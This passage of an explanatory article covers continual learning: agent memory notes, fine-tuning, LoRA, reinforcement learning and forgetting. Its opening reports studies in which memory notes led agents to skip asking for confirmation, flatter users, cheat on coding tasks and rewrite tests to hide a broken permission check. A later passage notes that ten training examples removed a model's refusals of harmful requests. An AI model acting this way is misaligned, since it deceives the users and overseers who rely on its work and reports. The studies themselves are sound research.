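The damage can happen when the agent writes the note or when it uses it. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. One note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". If a note omits the situation an instruction was meant for, an agent that follows the note exactly will also act without asking in every other situation where it should ask first. An agent can also overgeneralize from an accurate record. When Liang and colleagues supplied the original transcript instead of a note, the rate of unsafe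 actions was usually lower but still ranged from 10% to 60%.

Notes also distorted the models' judgement of work. After a user had described a painful experience and asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems 55% of the time when it was attributed to the user, up from 21%. Memories of a user who had suffered from overly gentle feedback had the opposite effect, with Opus 4.7 finding fault with about 60% of sound arguments, up from 1%.

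The coding experiment is the closest to ordinary skill learning. Agents repaired out-of-date tests for software that worked correctly, and many wrote in their notes that when a test disagrees with the code, they should update the test. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. After ten repair sessions, Sonnet 5 hid the defect in 82% of runs when it had its notes, 3% when it had no memory, and under 1% when it had the full transcript. A single repair session raised the rate to 54%.

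Stronger models weren't consistently safer. On a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. However, after the complaints about gentle feedback, Fable 5 found fault with more than half of the sound arguments.

Liang and colleagues chose tasks where the old lesson didn't apply, so these rates don't measure how often such mistakes happen in practice. They also loaded each note automatically, whereas a real memory system might not retrieve a note about an old to-do file before a payment run. Most of the models they tested were Anthropic's. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* reports a related problem across seven leading models, in which stored traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness affected actions to which they weren't relevant.

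Other evidence suggests that what a memory contains matters more than whether the model has one. *MemTrapBench* (2026) found that on one group of tasks, models scored 92% with no memory and 94% with harmless memories, but 31% with memories designed to mislead them about where one task ended and another began. In another example, the history described a child for whom adrenaline was unsafe because of a rare condition. The model still correctly recommended adrenaline for a different child with a severe allergic reaction. When the history also included abusive criticism for recommending adrenaline, the model avoided it for the new patient.

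## Training a new skill into the weights

A developer can train a lesson into the model's weights instead of saving it in notes. Training takes more compute than writing a note, and for some kinds of knowledge it works less well than showing the model the same text.

### One fine-tuning update

Suppose a developer wants a model to remember that the product-review database from Continual Learning Bench stores electronics prices in cents, and writes the training sentence "Electronics prices are in cents". One update works as follows:

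1. The model reads the sentence and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Electronics prices are in", it might give "cents" a probability of 0.1.
2. The software calculates the loss. At that position it is −ln(0.1), or 2.3, and it would be zero if the model had been certain of "cents".
3. The software works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. This rate of change is the weight's gradient.
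4. It moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls how far.

Each update changes the weights very little. The model gives each possible token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has a probability of 0.1, the loss changes at a rate of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 per unit of that token's score. If a weight multiplies an input of 0.5 to produce part of that score, its gradient is −0.9 × 0.5 = −0.45. With a learning rate of 0.0003, plain gradient descent raises the weight by 0.000135.

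In practice the software averages the gradients over a batch of examples. It also keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and uses them to adjust the size of the next step. The experiments described below from *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) mostly used a learning rate of 0.0003, batches of 8 or 16 examples, and 200 to 1,000 steps. With these settings, the model processed between 1,600 and 16,000 examples, counting repeats.

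### Low-rank adaptation

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, or tables of numbers. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original matrix *W* alone and learns a correction, which it builds by multiplying two much thinner matrices:

*W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A*

*A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns, *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns, where *r* is the rank, and *α* is a constant that scales the correction. At rank 16, *A* and *B* together hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 values, about 0.8% as many as *W*. Their product has the same dimensions as *W* but can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour doesn't change until training begins.

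Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example, provided the developer added corrections throughout the network and used a learning rate about ten times higher. LoRA fell behind once the dataset contained more information than its corrections could store, and it also performed worse with large batches. Transformer's warning that LoRA is unsuitable for larger changes of skill therefore seems right for very large datasets, but most fine-tuning uses much less data.

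The main saving is in memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. To train all of them, the software also has to store a gradient and two running averages for each weight, often at four bytes apiece, which brings the total to 112 gigabytes. Rank-16 corrections for every matrix in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B contain about 44 million weights and add less than one gigabyte. (Both methods also need room for the calculations on the training text.)

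LoRA also makes it practical to give each user a separate version of a model. The 44 million extra weights take up about 88 megabytes, and one server can hold many sets of them and use them at the same time for different people. Storing a set for each of a million users would take about 88 terabytes, compared with 16,000 terabytes for full copies of the model. But each user's version still needs its own data, training run and tests.

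### What a pass or fail can teach

In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard task can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and often the only feedback is whether it passed.

If the model passes with probability *p*, the result carries an average of

*H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)*

bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The maximum is one bit, when the model passes half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits, because a failure was almost certain anyway. A hundred attempts at that rate supply at most 8 bits.

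Common training methods get even less from a very hard task. They have the model attempt the same problem several times and compare each score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a success rate of 1%, all the attempts fail in 85% of groups of 16.

Pretraining supplies far more information than reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates about 3 bits per token for pretraining, and a rough calculation from GPT-4's presumed size and training data gives a similar figure. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of ordinary text provide about 30,000 bits, while a 10,000-token attempt graded only as pass or fail provides at most one.

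Thinking Machines Lab used this reasoning to predict that a very small LoRA correction would be enough for reinforcement learning. Its run on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, could supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 correction to Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, and it matched full fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts, which could supply at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte. For the same reason, Hugging Face now recommends smaller ranks for reinforcement learning in the documentation for TRL, its widely used training library.

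But reinforcement learning works much better than you would expect from these numbers. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds to thousands of steps, with strong gains in as few as ten. The essay's explanation is that nearly all the information a model gets from reinforcement learning is about success. When a model learns to predict every token of a worked solution, most of what it learns is about wording that doesn't affect whether the solution works.

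This is plausible because the amount of information needed depends on what the model can already do. If it already produces a thousand approaches to a problem, identifying the right one takes only about 10 bits. Rewards can't reinforce an approach the model never produces, so developers first train the model on material similar to the task until some of its attempts succeed.

Ten steps can also involve a lot of practice. At R1-Zero's rate of 512 attempts per step, they would take 5,120 attempts. That is very efficient compared with pretraining, but not compared with a person.

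### What one more skill costs

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel supports his claim that each new skill takes hundreds of experts by pointing to job listings at Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data. Some are for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, and others for lawyers who can write realistic reviews of a merger. He also says the industry earns billions of dollars a year.

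The listings show that developers buy very specialised data. They don't show how many people work on each skill or whether fewer would be enough, and Patel gives no count for any skill. What counts as one skill is also unclear, since the same hundred lawyers could supply examples for dozens. His claim may be roughly right for the professional work he has in mind, but he hasn't documented it.

The two runs described above also used fewer rollouts per task than Patel's figure of hundreds to thousands. Thinking Machines Lab's model made 32 attempts at each problem, and R1-Zero made 16 each time a question came up. The largest companies may well use more on harder tasks, but they rarely publish the number.

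The computing cost can be modest. DeepSeek put the cost of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at about $202,000, or 4 cents an attempt, not counting the much larger cost of making the original model. Expert labour could easily cost more. For example, hiring 200 experts for 50 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $1 million. That is $1 per user for a product with a million users, but far too much for a company to spend on teaching a model the habits of one 50-person office.

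Some tasks require further work. If no program can check the answers, people have to grade them. If the model has to practise in an application, someone has to build a copy where its mistakes do no harm. The developer then has to test the new skill on problems left out of the training, and retest old skills in case the training damaged them.

### Facts that don't work in reverse

Even successful training can leave a model with inflexible knowledge. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one identifying Daphne Barrington as the director of the film "A Journey Through Time". The models failed to produce her name when asked who directed the film. The researchers called this the reversal curse. Training on the sentence raises the probability of the film's title after the director's name, but does not directly raise the probability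 of the name after the title.

Fine-tuning is also slow to teach new facts. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on factual questions, some that it could already answer and some that it couldn't. It learned the new answers much more slowly, and as it learned them, it began to give more false answers to other questions.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the fault lies in the material or in how the model learns it. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its context window. On reversed questions about Berglund's celebrities, the model scored almost perfectly with the documents in context and close to zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always chose a name that had come at the end of a training sentence, regardless of the question.

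The researchers also wrote 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects, replacing the real words with invented ones. A model might be given the facts that "gruds" are "abmes" and that "abmes" are "rony", and have to infer that gruds are rony. Overall, models did better with the articles in context than after fine-tuning on them, but the gap was smaller than with the celebrities. Fine-tuned models also did better than chance on reversed facts here, perhaps because the articles contained other clues. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it has more than one way to connect eagles with birds. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, context helped hardly more than fine-tuning.

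Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found the opposite on a different kind of problem, learning simple artificial languages whose grammars produce strings of tokens such as digits. Eighteen open models each received between 1 and 1,024 example strings, either in context or through up to 50 passes of fine-tuning. The researchers tested whether each model gave correct strings a higher probability than strings that broke the grammar, sometimes by a single token. Fine-tuning usually did better when the test used the same language as the examples. On different languages the two methods did equally well, and they succeeded only when the new language was close to the original.

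Both results can be right because Ghosh and colleagues tested whether models absorbed a pattern from many examples, while Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested whether models could draw new conclusions from stated facts. Fine-tuning seems well suited to teaching a house style or a file format, and the context window seems well suited to holding a policy manual whose rules a model has to combine. However, all these models are small or old, and some of the models Ghosh and colleagues tested did nearly as well with the examples in context as with fine-tuning.

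### Better training notes

If a model can draw the right conclusions from a document in its context window, a developer can train it on both the document and those conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues had a model restate each sentence in different words and in the reverse order. They then put all the documents in its context window and asked it to connect each one with the others. Fine-tuning on the originals plus this new text worked much better than fine-tuning on the originals alone, and in many tests it also worked better than putting the documents in context.

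The database sentence from earlier could become "The category with prices in cents is electronics" and "Divide electronics prices by 100 before adding them to office-product prices". A student does something similar when working out the consequences of a new fact in a textbook. The model needs extra computation to produce these sentences, but no new information.

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, trains a model to write better notes of this kind. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes about it. SEAL fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each set, then tests each copy with questions about the passage, without showing it the passage. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write notes like those that led to the best answers.

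In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before it had seen the passages and 33.5% after fine-tuning on them. Adding notes the model wrote without SEAL training raised this to 39.7%. With notes it wrote after SEAL training, it reached 47.0%, slightly higher than with notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. SEAL takes a lot of computation, because it fine-tunes and tests a copy of the model to score each set of notes. When the model learned one passage after another, it also gradually forgot the earlier ones.

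Context distillation trains a model on a document's content without using written notes. One copy of the model has the document in its context window and another doesn't. Both process the same questions and answers, and training adjusts the second copy until its probabilities for each next token match the first's. Each token teaches more than it would in ordinary training, because the second copy learns from the first copy's probabilities for all the possible next tokens. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes this as a promising way to move a skill from context into weights, but notes that a developer can't do it for every context a model meets. Context distillation also can't teach the second copy anything that the first failed to understand.

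### Skills that researchers withheld

All these methods start from a model that may already know much of what it needs. In a November preprint, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much this prior knowledge helps by leaving chosen skills out of a model's training and adding them later.

Most of the models predicted moves in online chess games. In about 7% of positions, a player is in check and has to move the king, block the attack or capture the attacking piece. The researchers kept these replies in the input but excluded them from the loss, so training never corrected the models' predictions of them.

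Such a model with 64 million parameters gave 48% of its probability in these positions to moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2% for an ordinary model. But when the researchers looked only at legal replies, its top-ranked move matched the player's in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the ordinary model and 30% by chance. The model could pick a good legal reply, but hadn't learned that it had to respond to the check. Models trained only on games without checks also ranked the legal replies almost as well as ordinary models did.

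The researchers then put the missing replies back into training and counted the tokens until the model gave 60% of its probability to legal moves. From the most advanced checkpoint of each run, this took 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a model starting from random weights needed. The saved checkpoints didn't include the running averages of the gradients, so the team first ran 50 steps to restore them and bring the learning rate up to its normal level. Including those steps raises the figure to 3.1–7.5%. The lower range is the better measure of how much data about the skill the model needed, since the 50 steps contained no such data. The higher range is closer to the total amount of training required.

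The saving might have come from any kind of earlier training, so the researchers also tested an arbitrary rule. They scrambled the correct replies in a fixed way, so that each move always stood for the same other move. From random weights, the scrambled rule took about as many tokens to learn as the real one. Models that already knew chess needed 2.4–16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so most of the saving depended on the skill fitting with what the model knew. Earlier training still helped somewhat with the scrambled rule, which took the most advanced 9.7-million-parameter model about a tenth of the tokens it would have needed from scratch.

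### How the cost falls as a model improves

A skill became cheaper to add as the model improved at everything else. Marosi and Antal measured this using an ordinary model of the same size that had reached the same loss on the rest of the data. They compared its success at the skill with the target of 60%, measuring both in logits, where a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If the ordinary model was *s* logits above the target, the cost of adding the skill to the other model was roughly

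*cost = 0.30 × 10^(−1.12 · s)*

as a share of the tokens needed from scratch. That is 30% when the ordinary model has just reached the target, 2.3% when it is one logit above, and 0.17% at two logits. The fall was almost as steep for grammar in models of web text, but only about fourfold per logit for a chemical notation.

A model's score on the missing skill was a poor predictor of how much training it would need to learn it. Among pairs of models that scored near the bottom, the score correctly predicted which would need less training only 53% of the time, little better than chance. The logit measure was right 85% of the time. A model that fails a task completely may therefore be very close to learning it or very far from it.

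The researchers also worked out what happens when a model gets only some of the examples. In a given chess position, if it keeps a fraction *f* of the replies to check,

*odds(f) = f · odds(all) + (1 − f) · odds(none)*

where the odds are those of a legal reply over one that leaves the king in check. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 with all the examples and 1 to 2 with none. With a tenth of the examples, they are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35, so the chance of a legal reply is 57%, up from 33%. This predicted results closely for chess. It also worked reasonably well when a 7-billion-parameter model learned the capitals of countries from web text, but most other skills needed adjustments fitted to the data.

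The researchers trained another version of that model without any training on capitals. Starting from the latest checkpoint, the model then learned the capitals with 1.1% of the tokens needed from scratch in one run and 1.8% in another. Learning a list that gave each country the wrong capital took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true list.

### Does each new skill have to be expensive?

These experiments suggest that adding a skill doesn't always require a huge effort. A model with broad training can pick up a related skill with a small share of the original data, and the share falls as models improve. Similarly, in an earlier study, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered medical text out of a model's pretraining data, then restored the lost ability with less than 0.2% as much text as the pretraining used. Patel's estimate of hundreds of experts may therefore become outdated even if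 it is correct now.

A small share can still be a lot of examples. The most advanced 64-million-parameter chess model needed about 270,000 tokens, which contain roughly 19,000 replies to check. A smaller batch size reduced this to about 8,000. A child can learn the rule from one sentence and a few demonstrations. The comparison is a little unfair, because these models were trained only on chess moves, so nobody could explain the rule to them.

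The models' learning was also narrow. One model was trained on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked. Its probability of giving a legal reply to other knight checks rose from 57% to 90%, but in positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39% to 35%.

The experiment closest to real work involved the programming language Rust. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the Rust from a 7-billion-parameter model's training text, then resumed training on unfiltered text. The model closed half of the gap in predicting Rust terms after 9.4 million tokens, of which only about 21,000 were Rust. Its ability to write Rust recovered much more slowly. Before the unfiltered training, 18% of its programs compiled, meaning that they were valid enough to run, compared with 45% for a model that had seen all the Rust. Its compile rate rose to only 20% after 126 million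 tokens and to 37% after 500 million, of which about 1.1 million were Rust.

Teaching the chess rule with LoRA corrections of rank 4 or 16, or by training just one upper layer, took 1.3–7.4 times as many tokens as full training. This doesn't quite contradict Thinking Machines Lab's results, which came from much larger models and different tasks, but it means developers can't assume that LoRA always learns as much from each example.

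A learned skill could be transferred only between checkpoints from the same training run. The researchers calculated how a 64-million-parameter model's weights had changed when it learned to answer checks, and added the same changes to later checkpoints from its run. Those checkpoints gained the skill without further training. Adding the changes to a model that had started from different random weights did not give it the skill. A company that switches to an unrelated model would probably have to train the skill again.

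None of this tests Patel's claim directly, since legal advice and market research are much harder to grade than a reply to check. Many of the results also come from one or two runs of small models. Still, they suggest that the amount of training a skill takes depends heavily on how well it fits with what the model already knows. Much of what a new employee learns is closer to the scrambled rule. For example, general knowledge of databases doesn't reveal that this one stores electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. Adding a line about that to the context window takes far less compute than a training run.

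## Forgetting old skills while learning new ones

Training a new skill into a model's weights can damage skills the model already has, even when the network has enough capacity for both. A model with only two weights is enough to show how this happens.

The model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Task A has inputs (1, 1) and a target of 1, so weights of (0.5, 0.5) solve it exactly. Task B has inputs (1, 0) and a target of 0, but the same weights give 0.5. Training on B alone lowers the first weight to 0. The second weight stays at 0.5 because its input is 0, so changing it wouldn't affect the error. The final weights of (0, 0.5) solve B, but the model's output for A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

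Weights of (0, 1) solve both tasks, and training converges to them if it alternates between the two. Suppose each step makes the smallest change that solves one task. The first step on B takes the weights to (0, 0.5), a step on A takes them to (0.25, 0.75), and another on B takes them to (0, 0.75). Each round halves the remaining error on A, so the weights approach (0, 1). The model had enough capacity for both tasks and forgot A because of the order of its training.

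Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this kind of forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other digits, then trained it only on adding two, and it soon lost nearly all the earlier answers. Pretraining largely avoids this by shuffling all the data together, but a developer can't shuffle in data that arrives after the model is finished. According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), the most common way to add a lot of new data has been to discard the old network and train a new one from scratch on all the data, old and new. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time.

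### Four kinds of remedy

Replay mixes old examples into the new training, like the alternating steps above. It works well if the developer still has the old data. But Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that replay needs more old examples as the model learns more.

A second remedy protects the weights that matter most to old tasks. In elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, the loss becomes

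*new-task loss + (λ/2) × sum of F_i · (w_i − v_i)²*

where *v_i* is the old value of weight *w_i*, *F_i* is an estimate of its importance to the old task, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally to A. If *λ* and both values of *F* are 1 and the loss on B is half the squared error, training on B ends at (0.25, 0.5). The model then answers 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, so it solves neither. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it can't take account of the fact that lowering the first weight is harmless if the second rises by the same amount.

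The same trade-off appears in language models when a penalty of this type is added to LoRA. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), the penalty reduced forgetting by about 4 percentage points, but stronger versions made the model learn less or learn more slowly.

Developers can also restrict which weights change by freezing some layers or using LoRA. Freezing the first weight of the toy model would protect A completely but make B impossible to learn.

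The last remedy penalises changes in the model's outputs and leaves the weights free to move. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

*KL = sum of p_old × ln(p_old / p_new)*

where *p_old* and *p_new* are the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each possible output. It is zero if the two versions agree, and large if the new version has almost stopped producing something the old one often produced. In the toy model, a penalty on changing the answer to (1, 1) would let the weights reach (0, 1), because the answer there is still 1.

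This requires inputs on which to compare the two versions, and a language model can generate them itself. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) had models generate text resembling their training data and penalised drift on it, which nearly eliminated forgetting. The penalty also allowed fast fine-tuning, whereas using a low learning rate without it reduced forgetting but required many more steps. The method failed on a small model that the researchers had trained until it had almost no spare capacity. Capacity was the limit in that case, because the model could learn more only by overwriting something it had already learned.

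Pretraining can also make a model more resistant to forgetting. Sharpness-aware training favors weights where small changes in any direction hardly raise the loss. According to *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), among models that later learned code equally well, those pretrained this way forgot 80% less, and the method added to the benefit of elastic weight consolidation. The largest of these models had only 150 million parameters.

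### What LoRA gives up

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and maths. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on tests of its earlier abilities and the LoRA model 0.617. After training on coding instructions with answers, the scores were 0.414 and 0.509. On maths text the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.613 and 0.616. That text was mostly English sentences, so it probably differed less from the pretraining data.

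*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so the difference wasn't only because LoRA learned less. At high learning rates LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning, so a developer can't rely on it without testing.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The source of the training answers also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they compared reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy answers from elsewhere. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods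 at the same level of skill on the new task.

With reinforcement learning, scores on older tests barely changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning brought the new skill to a similar level but substantially weakened old ones. In maths, even a small improvement from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in other skills.

The researchers' explanation is that most tasks have many acceptable answers, and reinforcement learning tends to find ones close to what the model already does. They studied this with a small network that was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any digit that was odd or even to match. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 60%, "8" 20% and "7" 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so it mainly lowers the probability of "7". Supervised training with the label "8" moves nearly all the probability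 to "8". If both versions end with 1% on "7", both are right 99% of the time. But if the supervised one leaves only 0.5% on "4", the KL divergence from the original is about 0.43 for reinforcement learning and 3.15 for supervised training.

In this experiment, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34–58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%, even though the calculation uses no data from the old tasks.

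Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers trained the small network on the correct labels that would change it least. A form of reinforcement learning that ignores wrong answers protected old skills about as well as one that discourages them. Reinforcement learning seems to protect old skills because the model trains on its own current outputs, which researchers call on-policy training. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) came to the same conclusion. Models forgot a lot when they trained only on answers from their original version, and less when they wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

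### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, but often a developer has only an expert's worked example. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani et al., 2026) introduces a form of context distillation that trains on-policy from such examples. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the expert's example in its context window. Another copy, the student, writes answers without seeing the example and learns to match the teacher's predictions on those answers. The training therefore corrects mistakes that the model actually makes, whereas ordinary context distillation can train on answers that the model would never have written by itself.

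Self-distillation depends on the teacher's ability to use the example. On one set of tool-use tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the correct call 42% of the time without an example and 100% of the time with one. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too poor a teacher, but 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion.

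The researchers then taught one model science, tool use and medicine in sequence. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with supervised fine-tuning it began losing each skill as soon as training on the next one started. Self-distillation also worked better for teaching facts. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of direct questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. However, self-distillation took about four times as long, and the model still lost some of its earlier abilities.

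A related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), did much worse over four tasks. In SDPO, the teacher sees feedback on the model's attempts. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used SDPO and GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, to train models on maths, science, tool use and coding, in that order. After the maths stage, SDPO scored 56.4% on competition problems, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of training, SDPO had fallen to 34.4% on those problems. It scored 9.9% on tool use, down from 48.9% before any of the training. GRPO finished above its starting level in every category.

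That SDPO run kept the teacher's weights fixed within each stage. In another version, the teacher's weights followed the student's quickly, and the model's performance fell to nearly zero after the third task. This is probably because the student copies the teacher's unwanted behaviors along with the useful ones, and an updated teacher then reinforces the unwanted ones. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a milder case, in which models began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Wang's results show that training on a model's own outputs isn't enough to prevent forgetting, but they don't refute the earlier results, because the two studies used different methods and models.

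### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues tried to give new facts a place of their own. They replaced part of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of one million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. The model uses only a tiny fraction of the slots for any one token. Some of those slots help with grammar and other general work, though, so changing every slot that a new fact uses would still do damage. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score:

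*score = (c/C) × ln((N + 1)/(n + 1))*

*c* is the number of times the new material uses the slot, and *C* is the total for all slots. *N* is the number of comparison batches of ordinary text, and *n* is how many of them use the slot. With 1,000 comparison batches, a slot used in all of them scores zero, however often the new material uses it. A slot that accounts for 0.1% of the new material's uses and is used in only nine comparison batches scores 0.001 × ln(1,001/10), or 0.0046. When the model learned single facts, training changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots.

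The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with 64 paraphrases of each. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the selected slots, although it learned the new facts equally well with all three methods.

Later work was less favourable. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and colleagues added memory slots to an existing model with 500 million parameters. Its score on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of its older abilities stayed within about a point of their starting values. The model forgot more with LoRA and full fine-tuning, but it also learned more.

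*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a memory whose parts change at different speeds. If one block of weights changes every few hundred tokens and another every million, new material can overwrite the fast block without immediately disturbing the slow one. The slow block also has to change eventually, so it could still suffer interference later. The paper used long documents, such as medical records and research papers, to measure the effect of adding more blocks with different update speeds. This mainly tests memory within one context.

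### Lost or only hidden?

A model that fails a test it used to pass may still have the knowledge it needs. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

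To see what remained, they briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Practice on other people's birthdays couldn't have restored facts the model had lost. When they did this 150 steps into the new task, the model scored almost 100%, and at the end of the task it still scored 96%. The drop in accuracy therefore came mostly from losing the ability to use its knowledge to answer those questions. Freezing the lower layers during the new training raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. None of the other remedies tested exceeded 22%.

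In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that hidden knowledge sometimes returns without practice on old material. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose home towns and other details came from separate lists. They then trained it only on new people whose details came from B's list. The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as the same training continued, and then slowly declined.

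The collapse happened because the network represents all questions about home towns similarly, so the first updates shifted its internal representations of them in the same direction, towards the towns on B's list. The facts about group A kept their positions relative to one another. Once the model had learned the new people individually, this shared shift became a hindrance and training reversed it. The slow decline came from small changes to individual facts, which kept accumulating. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

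A real language model with one billion parameters showed the same pattern when it learned random facts about invented people. When it learned who made real products, it never recovered the old facts on its own. The researchers think the common push stayed useful in this case because a product's type hints at its maker. But removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, so training had hidden them rather than erased them.

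Even if a model's knowledge is only hidden, users get wrong answers until someone repairs the model. The repair can take very little training. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, training on ten examples eliminated a model's refusals of harmful requests, and training on ten refusals restored nearly all of them. But a developer first has to notice which ability is missing.

### Networks that stop learning

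Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it by training a network on a series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two categories of images, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. Each task had 1,200 training images and the tasks didn't get harder, so lower scores on later tasks meant the network was learning less well.

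Networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear model, which can't learn complex visual features, and some did worse. In similar experiments, many of the networks' units had become almost permanently inactive, and others had become too alike to be useful.

The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the least useful units. It adds these steps to ordinary training:

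1. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness, *u*. After each example, the new value is *0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of |w|)*, where *h* is the unit's output and the *w*s are the weights on its outgoing connections.
2. At intervals, it picks the unit with the lowest estimate and gives it new random incoming weights.
3. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit can't disrupt what the network already knows.
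4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a set number of updates, since its usefulness also starts at zero.

The algorithm replaces units slowly. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512, a rate of one in 100,000 per unit per step. On the image pairs, replacing units kept the network learning well over thousands of tasks. Ordinary weight decay also prevented much of the loss of learning ability.

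These experiments used small networks, and the researchers say that the problem may not appear over just a few tasks. They considered a systematic test on large language models too expensive. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that language models already use weight decay and layer normalisation, which can reduce the problem. Dohare and colleagues agree that weight decay helps, but normalisation made the problem worse in their tests.

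### How serious interference still is

*RL's Razor* accepts that larger models and more pretraining help, but calls forgetting a persistent obstacle. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that researchers have focused too much on forgetting. He points out that language models go through several very different stages of training, and that the finished models wouldn't work if each stage destroyed what they had learned in earlier ones.

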